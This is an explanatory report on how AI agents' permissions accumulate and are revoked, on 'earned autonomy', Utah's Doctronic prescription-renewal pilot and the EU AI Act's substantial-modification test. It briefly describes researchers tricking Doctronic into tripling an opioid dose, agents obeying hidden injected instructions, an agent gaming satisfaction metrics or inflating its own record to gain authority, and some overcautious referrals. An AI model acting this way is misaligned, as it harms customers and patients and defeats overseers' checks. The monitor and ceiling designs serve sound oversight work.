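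These checks stop an agent from using authority that has already been withdrawn or narrowed. They would not have stopped the programmer's agent from running `git push`, because nobody had reduced its permission. To prevent the push, the programmer would have had to limit the permission to the testing phase from the beginning.

### Separate approvals that add up

A principal can consider every change carefully and still lose track of the total. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user wants to buy one item, but the purchase request times out and the agent may try again. If the first purchase went through without the agent receiving confirmation, a second successful attempt leaves the user with two items, even though each attempt was within the permission to buy one. To prevent this, the system can reserve part of the allowed quantity before each attempt and hold it until it knows whether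 the purchase went through. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get authorization and name bounds on aggregation as one of the two main remaining gaps.

Approvals also accumulate in ordinary use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that after 64 harmless tasks, stored approvals let Gemini CLI run 84% of the actions that would have required approval at the start, compared with 12% for Codex.

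The hypothetical shop's changes add up similarly. In this version, the shop has its fraud-checking agent from the start and raises the refund limit only to $200. Refunds and store credits total $1.25 million a month, and the fraud agent checks every payment the refund agent decides on. At the error and catch rates given earlier, 0.4% of the money checked goes to wrong claims while the fraud agent reads the records, and 1.6% once it relies on summaries.

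| Change (constructed example, per month) | Who decides on it | Money moved with no person examining it | Expected wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The owner | $150,000 | $600 |
| The agent issues store credits | Customer service | $230,000 | $920 |
| The limit rises from $50 to $200 | Finance | $530,000 | $2,120 |
| Staff sign 70% of larger refunds unread | Nobody | $1,034,000 | $4,136 |
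| The fraud agent relies on summaries | A developer | $1,034,000 | $16,544 |

The unread refunds total $504,000, which is 70% of the $720,000 in requests above $200. By the end, the share of the money paid without a person examining it has risen from 12% to 83%. That is about seven times as much money, and the fraction of it that goes to wrong claims is four times as high, so expected wrong payments increase almost 28-fold.

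Assessing the changes one at a time would not have revealed this. If each change were made alone, the credits would add $320 a month in wrong payments, the higher limit $1,200, the unread signatures $2,856 and the summaries $1,800. A manager who added these to the original $600 would expect about $6,800, less than half the true figure, because the effect of each change depends on the changes already made. Attaching the summaries on the first day would have added $1,800 a month, but attaching them last added about $12,400.

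The combined change may still be worthwhile. Staff used to review 4,000 refunds a month at $4 each and now review 300, which saves $14,800. If they caught every error in the refunds they read, the first three changes together add only about $3,500 in wrong payments, far less than the shop saves. It would save even more if staff read the largest refunds instead of a random 30%. The summaries cost far more than they save, which is only some of the fraud agent's time. A manager who saw all four changes together could easily have spotted which one to reverse. But in this shop, four different people or groups would each have to notice that their change was part of a larger one.

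### Whether expansions outlast contractions

No study seems to have tracked a set of agents over time and counted how often people widened or narrowed the agents' authority. The closest comparison is with human employees. *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (Schneier, 2009) reported estimates by a researcher named Johnson that 50% to 90% of employees in large organisations have more access than they should. Organisations almost never took away access they had granted, and Johnson could predict how long someone had worked at a company from how much access they had.

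The likely reasons apply to agents too. Somebody asks for a change when a missing permission stops an agent's work, but an unneeded permission causes no immediate problem, and removing it might break a task that nobody remembers. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, told IT Brew in *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open up permissions to solve a specific problem and then forget to close them. Baron (2026) notes in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* that narrowing the permissions an agent inherits from a person's account often takes manual work.

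People do sometimes reduce an agent's authority. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, and Amazon required peer review for changes to its live systems. Both did so after something had gone wrong, whereas the earlier expansions had been routine. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the idea that excess permissions get attention only once they cause trouble.

Surveys suggest that many organisations aren't well prepared to take authority back. Of the 228 IT and security professionals in Baron's report, who answered in January 2026, only 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and another 35% were moderately confident. Asked how they would limit an agent's access, 49% mentioned disabling its identity and 42% shutting down its computing environment, but only 33% could change its access rules in real time, and 7%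 had no clear way of revoking access. An organisation that can only switch an agent off has a reason to tolerate small excesses of authority, because removing them would also stop the agent's useful work.

In a second survey, of 418 professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that only 21% said their organisation had a formal process for retiring agents, and warned that many agents people no longer use still have their permissions. Companies that sell identity software for agents paid for both surveys and helped write the questions. The answers describe what respondents believe about their own organisations, and nobody tested how quickly those organisations could revoke access.

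Research on agents has a similar imbalance. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep their memory between tasks, found only a few papers that deal directly with permissions. These include mechanisms for granting and checking permission, but almost none for revoking it or letting it expire. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested expiry by comparing two systems that gave programming agents the same temporary permissions at the same points in a task. Only one withdrew each permission when the subtask that required it ended. That system then refused all ten attempts to use an old permission, while the other allowed all ten. Agents completed their tasks equally often with both. Ten planned attempts don't show how often agents would misuse leftover permissions, but the results suggest that automatic expiry can prevent such misuse with little effect on task completion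 when software can tell that a subtask has ended.

Reversing one change may also restore much less supervision than it seems to. Suppose the constructed shop lowers its refund limit from $200 back to $50. Staff then receive an extra 3,000 refunds a month. If they still read 30% of what they receive, the money that moves without a person examining it falls only from $1,034,000 to $944,000. If they have time for only 300 cases a month and pick them at random, that amount rises to about $1,174,000, because they spend much of their time on small refunds and miss more of the large ones.

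Revoking a permission doesn't always stop the actions it allowed. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an administrator who cancels an agent's task, revokes its credential and sees its program close. The agent had already placed a job in another company's queue and made a reservation there, so a program at that company can still complete the transaction. The agent may also have used its credential to obtain others, which can remain valid after the original is revoked.

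Zhu and Wang propose that each outside service refuse new actions under the old authority and account for those it had already accepted. Until every service has confirmed this, the administrator should treat the result as unknown, however long that takes. The administrator can't simply shut down everything the agent used, because another user may have authorised some of the same work. In tests with simulated services, cancelling the task did not stop a job the agent had already scheduled, but a block at the service did.

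By then, some effects can't be undone. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access can't bring back information that someone has already received. If the shop's records agent has sent a customer's address to a stranger, removing its link to the mailing agent protects only the other customers.

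## Whether good performance should earn an agent more authority

Organisations often give an agent more authority because it has used its existing authority well, much as a new employee might get a higher spending limit after a good first year. Zhang and Zhang call this earned autonomy and cite guidance from Amazon Web Services, the security training company KnowBe4 and the Cloud Security Alliance as examples.

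Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, propose a supervised version. In their example, a customer-support agent gets a refund request from a long-standing customer that no rule covers. The agent asks a supervisor for temporary permission to settle the case itself and explains its reasoning. The supervisor can approve, reject or modify the request. If the agent keeps resolving similar cases well, its limits are widened to include them. Biswas and colleagues also allow for software to adjust the limits without direct human involvement.

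The argument for earned authority has five premises:

1. An agent's past results predict its future results.
2. The cases it would newly decide resemble those it has already handled.
3. The record of its results is trustworthy.
4. People can undo the errors it will still make.
5. Withholding authority has costs.

### What a clean record can show

A few good results predict very little, so it helps to know how many are enough. Suppose an agent decides n independent cases, someone checks them all, and every decision is right. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

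(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so **p ≈ 3/n**. The error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2% after 250 cases without an error, and 0.3% after 1,000. One error among the 250 would raise that upper limit to about 1.9%.

Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on what an error costs.

| Clean cases (constructed example) | Upper bound on error rate | Average loss per case at that bound, if an error costs $50 | If it costs $1,000 | If it costs $100,000 |
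|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | $0.60 | $12 | $1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $0.15 | $3 | $300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | $0.015 | $0.30 | $30 |

After 1,000 clean cases, a $4 review is clearly a waste of money if an error costs $50, but if an error could cost $100,000, the review may still be worth its price even after 10,000 clean cases.

Rare, large losses are the hardest to rule out from an agent's track record. Suppose an agent makes a $100,000 mistake in one of every 10,000 cases on average. Its average loss is $10 per case, but it has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 cases without making the mistake.

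An organisation can also misuse the formula by waiting for a long run of correct decisions. Suppose the hypothetical shop promises its refund agent a higher limit after 250 correct decisions in a row, and restarts the count after each error. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time needs about 7,800 cases on average to reach 250. At 6,000 refunds a month, that takes under six weeks. The shop should instead choose a batch of cases in advance and count every error in it.

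### Whether the record describes the next case

The formula assumes that the agent stays the same. If someone replaces its model or rewrites its instructions, the old results are for a different agent. Restarting the count after any important change works if changes are rare. Staff at the hypothetical shop receive 800 refund requests a month between $200 and $1,000, so they could check 750 of them in about four weeks, but they would never finish if the agent changed every week.

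The comparison with employees is also limited because an agent has no career to lose. Shajari points out that organisations can trust staff with broad authority partly because misconduct could lead to dismissal, a damaged reputation or a court case. An employee promoted for a good record still has these reasons to behave well. Companies can replace some of these safeguards with software, for example by requiring independent approval, but others have no obvious equivalent.

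As Zhang and Zhang note, evidence of competence doesn't establish that an agent resists prompt injection either. An agent could settle 1,000 honest requests correctly and then obey the first hidden instruction it receives by email. Testers can plant attacks to check for this, but real attackers may use methods the testers didn't think of.

Even without attackers, the cases an agent handles after gaining authority may differ from those it handled before. A month of 6,000 correct refunds of up to $50 would put the upper bound on the constructed agent's error rate at 0.05%, but only for refunds of that size. The agent could get half of all $900 claims wrong without this showing in its record, because it has never decided one. Larger claims may involve different products, more complicated histories and more determined fraud.

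The shop can build a record of how the agent handles larger refunds by comparing its recommendations with decisions that staff make before seeing them. But customers may behave differently once staff stop checking claims of that size. Some actions are also hard to rehearse. Zhang and Zhang observe that an agent can't show it uses a software release tool safely if it has never had access to it. Practice in a test environment helps only to the extent that the environment resembles the real one.

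### Who produces the record

The agent in Biswas and colleagues' example sometimes offers partial refunds and goodwill gestures that please customers but depart from company guidelines. If the company measures success by customer satisfaction, the agent can earn more authority by giving away money, including to dishonest customers.

An agent often helps to produce the evidence, such as test results and records of completed tasks, that would justify its promotion. Zhang and Zhang object that this gives the agent partial control over its own privileges. The best reply is to have someone other than the agent check a random sample of these results and records against the original evidence.

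A reviewer will still miss some errors. If reviewers catch a share r of errors and find none in n cases, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is 3/(rn) instead of 3/n. After 250 cases, this is 2.4% for reviewers who catch half of all errors. It is about 9% for reviewers who catch only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. A long run of reviews that find nothing may therefore be a reason to improve the reviews before trusting the agent.

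### Reversing mistakes and the price of waiting

An organisation that rewards an agent by removing reviewers also removes the people most likely to notice errors in time to undo them. The hypothetical shop could compensate by holding refunds between $50 and $200 for a day while staff check a random sample. If they found an unusual number of errors, the shop could stop the remaining refunds before paying them. No similar check would help after the agent had sent someone's home address.

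The fifth premise is the hardest to dispute. In the constructed shop, reviewing refunds between $50 and $200 costs at least twice as much as it saves and makes customers wait. However, the organisation that saves money isn't always the one harmed by the errors. The shop pays for refunds it shouldn't have made, so it has a reason to watch for them. It may be less careful about refunds it wrongly refuses, because the customer bears that loss.

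### A ceiling that results cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang accept that an agent may earn more authority up to a limit, but object to letting its performance raise the limit itself. In their model, a principal who grants authority fixes three things at the start:

- a ceiling B, the set of effects that the agent may ever cause under this grant;
- a starting authority, which lies within the ceiling;
- a transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives.

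The system can later propose a different active authority. It may always propose less. To propose more, it needs whatever evidence the grant specifies. A monitor, which is software that the agent cannot alter, then applies one rule:

**active authority = proposed authority ∩ B**

The symbol ∩ means that only effects in both sets remain. Suppose the example shop caps refunds at $200 and store credits at $50, and at first lets the agent issue refunds up to $50. After several good months, the system proposes refunds up to $500 and credits up to $50. The agent gets refunds up to $200 and credits up to $50. Only a new grant from the shop's owner can raise those limits.

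The transition envelope works separately from the ceiling. The owner might let the grant continue after the agent adds new notes to its memory, but not after a switch to another company's model. After such a switch, the monitor would suspend the grant before the next payment, even if that payment was a $10 refund well within the ceiling, because the owner never agreed to let the new model pay it.

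Zhang and Zhang prove that every protected effect, meaning every effect the monitor is supposed to control, stays within at least one ceiling that the user has issued. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. An action never has effects beyond those the monitor verified when it admitted the request.
3. All active authority, including authority passed to other agents, lies within a ceiling issued by the user.
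4. The agent cannot control the monitor.

The actual effects must lie within the ceiling, because they lie within the request, the request lies within the active authority, and the active authority lies within the ceiling.

These assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The first fails if the hypothetical agent can reach the payment service without going through the monitor, and the second fails if a tool secretly forwards data to another company.

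Even when all four hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent makes good decisions or does what the user wants. For example, the agent could refund $150 to a fraudster and stay within a $200 ceiling. The theorem also doesn't rule out information flowing between effects that the user permitted separately, such as reading a private file and sending an email.

If an agent's results determine how much of its authority is active, and the agent can produce all the required evidence itself, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to raise its authority to the ceiling. The owner should therefore be willing to let the agent use any authority up to the ceiling from the first day. Requiring good results can still reduce ordinary mistakes, because it keeps an unproven agent on a lower limit. To get a tighter guarantee against attackers, the owner needs a condition that the agent can't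 satisfy alone, such as a manager's signature or an independent evaluation.

Active authority also tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces the system to propose less. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any authority the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This limits how much authority the agent usually has, but it doesn't improve the guarantee, since the agent can earn the authority back in the same way.

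### Evidence that stops applying

In Shajari's system, an agent's authority can shrink because the reasons for it no longer hold. Evidence must be both valid and applicable to current conditions, so a trading agent's valid test results from a calm market stop counting when the market becomes turbulent. New or restored evidence can raise the agent's authority again, but never above the limit set by the principal.

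This fits the argument for earned authority better than a series of permanent promotions does, because if good evidence justifies giving an agent more authority, losing that evidence should justify giving it less. It also addresses the second premise by requiring someone to state when the old results apply. But the system can respond only to conditions that someone has listed and that software can observe.

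Shajari tested the system on a set of trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests covered whether the system cut the agent's authority when evidence stopped applying, restored it when the evidence returned, rejected orders approved under an earlier version of that authority, and ignored changes that should have no effect. Shajari presents the results as evidence about one implementation in one field. They indicate that the software can follow its rules, but not that the rules would prevent losses in a real market or that the same approach would work for medical or social harms.

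### Choosing the ceiling

A critic could say that a fixed ceiling doesn't solve the problem, since somebody still has to choose it. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this difficulty. A high ceiling guarantees little, but lowering it interrupts useful work. An owner whose agent has done well for a year will also be tempted to cite that record when issuing a new grant with a higher ceiling. Performance would then still raise the ceiling, though only with the owner's approval.

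The signature is still worth having if the owner uses it to set a ceiling based on how much they could afford to lose if everything went wrong at once. The constructed agent initially pays about $5,000 a day, so a ceiling of $10,000 a day would leave room for busy periods and limit what a hijacked agent could pay before staff checked the accounts the next morning. Past results help to estimate how often the agent will be wrong, but the shop can choose the ceiling without that estimate, and a longer record of correct refunds doesn't mean it can afford a larger loss.

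This method works less well for harms that have no clear price. The owner might leave some of them out of the ceiling, for example by never letting the agent send a customer's address to anyone else.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has been testing earned authority in medicine with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients choose a medicine from a list of about 190, answer some questions and pay $4.

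The state's contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets a nearly fixed limit on the AI's authority. The AI may renew a listed medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. The office's director must approve any change to these terms in writing, so good results alone can't extend the list. The state can also end the agreement at any time.

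Below that ceiling, physicians review less as cases accumulate.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 in each group of medicines | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards |
| 3 | Later cases | A random sample |

Published accounts of Doctronic's Utah pilot differ on the details. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. Healthesystems counts the first 250 patients overall, while Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system had to renew at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes.

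With 250 error-free renewals in a class, the upper bound on its error rate is 1.2%. If the 250 were spread evenly over all nine classes, each would have about 28, and the bound would be about 10%. Even 250 per class is only about a dozen for each medicine on the list, so the bound for any one medicine is above 20%. The renewals may not be independent either. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 renewals may involve far fewer than 250 people.

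In practice, the record has been flawed. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Counting approval by either physician raised the figure to 97%. But the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

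The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers thought 69% of these referrals were right and 31% were overly cautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Physicians disagree with each other, so a reviewer's disagreement with the AI is not necessarily an error. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. The comparison is sensible, but the reviewers judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no evidence in public documents that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or physician's notes. Some medicines on the list require blood tests for safe use. If a test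 result is alarming but neither the AI nor the reviewer sees it, they can agree on a dangerous renewal, and their agreement will be recorded as a success.

Doctronic later gave the state figures for January to September, which local journalists obtained. Of 2,317 requests, the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Nonalgorithmic doesn't give the number reviewed. If it was 600, the rate of these disagreements would be about 2.2%, with an upper bound of 3.4%. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's data for the state.

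The AI may not have been given more authority because it has completed too few renewals. It would need 250 in each of nine classes, or 2,250 in total, almost four times as many as it had completed by September. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian report from October, states that a physician still had to approve every recommendation before it reached the pharmacy. After nine months, the AI was doing most of the work, but it had no effective authority to renew a prescription if the physicians really examined each case.

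Doctronic's proposal for the pilot relied partly on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But the pilot involves deciding whether a long-term medicine is still safe, which is a different task from choosing a treatment for a new complaint.

The record of ordinary use also contains little about deliberate misuse. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) describes security researchers who tricked the system behind the service into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine. The state replied in its status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard limits prevent the AI from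 dispensing controlled substances. The hard limits are more reassuring because they don't depend on how the AI responds to a trick.

There are good reasons to want the pilot to succeed. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and patients who can't easily renew a prescription may stop taking a medicine they need. But patients can already renew quickly online in the current phase, in which physicians review every case, so moving to the next phase would mainly save physicians' time and shorten some waits. In its spring status report, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

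A system may also change after building the record used to justify giving it more authority. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where reviewers found it too cautious. The tuned version would refer fewer cases to a physician, so the old version's results might understate the new version's errors. Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, warns in TechTarget's report that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original received.

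Utah has made promotion more demanding in three pilots it announced in October, one of which also covers prescription renewals. *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA*, a French report, says companies must get regulators' written consent before they move to a phase with less human review. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* adds that independent evaluators will assess the products. An AI system can't satisfy either condition through its own results. Regulators could also tie their consent to the version that physicians reviewed, so a company would have to collect a new record before making its system less cautious.

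## When law and standards require a fresh assessment

Utah's regulators decide for each pilot whether an AI system may move to a phase with less human review. The European Union's AI Act has a general test for when a changed system needs a new assessment, but it covers only "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan.

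*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places customer-service agents that pay refunds under data-protection law and the EU AI Act's transparency rules, and treats them as high-risk only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions. The hypothetical shop could therefore let its agent pay out $1,034,000 a month instead of $150,000 without a new assessment under the Act. But the agent would become high-risk if it judged which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, even if the sums were small.

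### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells it or puts it into service. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, is responsible for the assessment. A company that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties.

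Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" of a system that is already on the market or in use. As Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains, a change counts if both of these are true:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

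The Act treats a substantially modified system as new, so it needs a new conformity assessment. According to the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider can still use existing tests and documents for anything the change didn't affect.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the transition envelope in Zhang and Zhang's model, which lists the changes that don't end a grant of authority. Providers can choose how many changes to cover in advance. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment takes more work but spares the provider and its customers later assessments.

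Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider without developing anything from scratch. The official text at the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* names three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third would apply to the hypothetical shop if it bought a general customer-service agent and used it to judge creditworthiness. The shop would take on a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that particular system, but would have to help the shop. Amendments in July 2026 specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider would not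 have to help if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A shop that ignored such a notice would still have a provider's duties but might be unable to fulfil them.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in the technical standards and in setting up national assessment bodies. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

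### Applying the test to an agent's authority

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs, then adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos and recommends whom to hire. Adding the feature is likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't anticipate it. New tools are generally the clearest case of substantial modification because they add functions whose risks nobody has assessed, though a tool that duplicates an existing function may change little.

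Changed thresholds are harder to classify. Suppose the retailer uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The risks may shift even though no code or training data has changed, and Schnurr treats the case as unclear. The need for a fresh assessment may depend on whether the vendor assessed the whole range of settings or only the default.

A change to when people review the system's decisions is more likely to count, because human oversight is one of the high-risk requirements. If the provider's assessment assumed that staff would read every rejection, a new rule that they read one in ten undermines that assessment. But if the rule stays the same and staff stop reading, it is doubtful that anyone has made a "change to an AI system". In the constructed shop, signing refunds without reading them removed more money from human control than any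 other step. A test based on changes to the system could miss the same habit in a hiring department.

When an agent's workflow role widens, the need for a fresh assessment depends mainly on whether its purpose changes. The retailer's system was assessed for ranking outside applicants. Using it to pick employees for promotion would move it to another listed use, a change Schnurr presumes to be substantial. Extending it from entry-level jobs to every job in the company would keep it within the same listed use, and it is unclear whether that change would be substantial.

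A role can also widen from preparing a decision to influencing it. The Act lets a provider classify some systems in listed areas as not high-risk if they only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk. An agent that puts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that recommends whom to interview probably would not. Everyday use blurs this boundary. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all employees a general assistant. The HR department starts using it to summarise CVs, and then to compare candidates. No manager decided to deploy a hiring system, and it isn't clear when the company would become the provider of one.

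Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a firm can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by adding a human reviewer at the end. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the guidelines classify a system by its purpose, whoever makes the final decision. So an agent that recommends loans to an officer can be high-risk before it approves any. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) had warned of a related tactic, in which a firm adds a human "veneer" and argues that its product isn't autonomous enough to be an AI system at all. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which would give firms a reason to try.

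The test for substantial modification works least well for changes in how systems coordinate. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and the third uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor then recalibrates its system, as its change plan allows, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives estimates outside the range on which its vendor tested it, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The hospital's process as a whole may become more dangerous without any single system counting as substantially modified.

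Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Mondaq, systems whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual count as a single system for classification, and this extends to agents that coordinate their actions. This rule would stop a company from splitting a high-risk agent into several that look harmless, but it leaves open who must reassess the hospital's process when one vendor updates its part. Schnurr notes that the Act also doesn't seem to directly require someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider.

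### Where scholars disagree

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats substantial modification as a question of when a changed system is still the same system. Ferrario argues that it is the same only if it keeps its function, the requirements that define what counts as working properly, and the degree to which it meets them. In one example, the provider of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients retrains it during an outbreak, adds constraints to make it fairer to older patients, and introduces a new kind of explanation. The system's accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. By Ferrario's criterion, it is a different system unless the provider had planned these changes.

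Schnurr starts from the EU product law tradition, where the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and warns that a very broad reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. Schnurr's and Ferrario's approaches give the same result for a dangerous new tool but can differ on a safety improvement. Schnurr's has a practical advantage for agents, since a company should be able to tighten an agent's limits the same day it finds a problem. Ferrario's would cover changes that their makers wrongly believe to be improvements. The wording of Article 3(23) allows either approach, because it refers to compliance being "affected" without specifying a direction. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

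Small changes that add up are another difficulty. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of updates, none of them substantial alone, has together become a substantial modification, though they would have to weigh the cost of the check against its benefit. The paper raises this option even though it would add to the work of companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among those that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. In the constructed shop, where four changes together increased wrong payments almost 28-fold, a yearly check would have compared the last row of the table with the first. Without such a check, each new assessment may start from the latest version, leaving the total change since the original unexamined.

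### Drift that nobody can measure

The test compares a system with the version its provider assessed. This works poorly if the system's behaviour changes gradually and nobody can say by how much. An agent can change this way without an update, for example by accumulating memories or adjusting to feedback.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The exemption for planned changes wouldn't help the provider of such an agent, because it covers only changes within what the provider assessed, and the provider can't show that the drift stayed within those limits. On this view, the provider fails to comply by not measuring the drift, even if the agent behaves well. No court or regulator has ruled on this legal argument. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically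 on AI agents or on behaviour that changes while they run.

Nannini and colleagues recommend beginning with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Comparing this year's inventory with last year's would also help reveal growth in the agent's effective authority. But the inventory wouldn't show that an agent now refuses older applicants more often. To detect that, the provider would need to rerun a fixed set of test cases at intervals and compare the answers.

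Agents with many tools pose a related problem that measurement alone can't solve. Schnurr points out that a general-purpose agent connected to a company's systems may begin a high-risk activity while pursuing a broader goal. Article 25 applies to a person who changed the system's purpose, but in this case nobody did. The Act doesn't make clear whether responsibility falls on the company that built the agent or the company that gave it access to its systems.

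Some changes need no new assessment but still make a system harder to supervise. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that people learn from experience when to trust a system, and that an update can make what they learned wrong without their noticing. A nurse who has learned that a certain alarm is usually false may keep ignoring it after an update makes it reliable. Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, as frequent approval prompts do. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose thresholds, so that users hear only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system.

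### Approving a change plan in advance

US medical-device regulation has a more formal version of the planned change. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its device. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe the framework, the manufacturer sets out in the plan which kinds of change to expect and how it will keep the device safe and effective while making them. It also monitors how the device performs in real use. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

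The European exemption works similarly, but often without the outside review that an FDA plan receives. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it both writes the list of planned changes and judges whether the list is acceptable.

A plan of this kind could cover an agent's authority. The constructed shop's owner might approve in advance that the refund limit will rise to $200 once staff have checked 1,000 recommendations for larger refunds and found no errors, and fall back to $50 if a monthly sample contains more than a set number of errors. The plan must also cover combinations of changes. Ten changes that can each be on or off allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 versions of the agent, and a reviewer who has approved the changes one by one has considered very few of these. Allowing at most two changes to be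 active at once would leave only 56 versions and make the plan easier to assess.

### Bank guidance without agents, and a proposal to fill the gap

US banks have long followed official guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money or breaking rules because a mathematical model is wrong. Under this guidance, a model should have an owner, test results and a recorded approval. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) reports that regulators replaced the old guidance on 17 April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI from the new version. The regulators also said they would ask for information on how banks use such systems. Other laws, such as those on fair lending, still apply to banks' agents, but there is no US supervisory template for how a bank should control changes to the agents.

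Akhtyamov proposes one for agents that help to decide on credit. The model stays fixed, and only the harness may change, because reviewers can read a change to instructions or tool logic line by line and undo it. Software proposes a change and tests it on past cases. A gate admits it only if it passes two tests:

1. It reduces the kind of error it was meant to fix by more than chance would explain.
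2. It turns no more than 0.5% of previously correct decisions into wrong ones.

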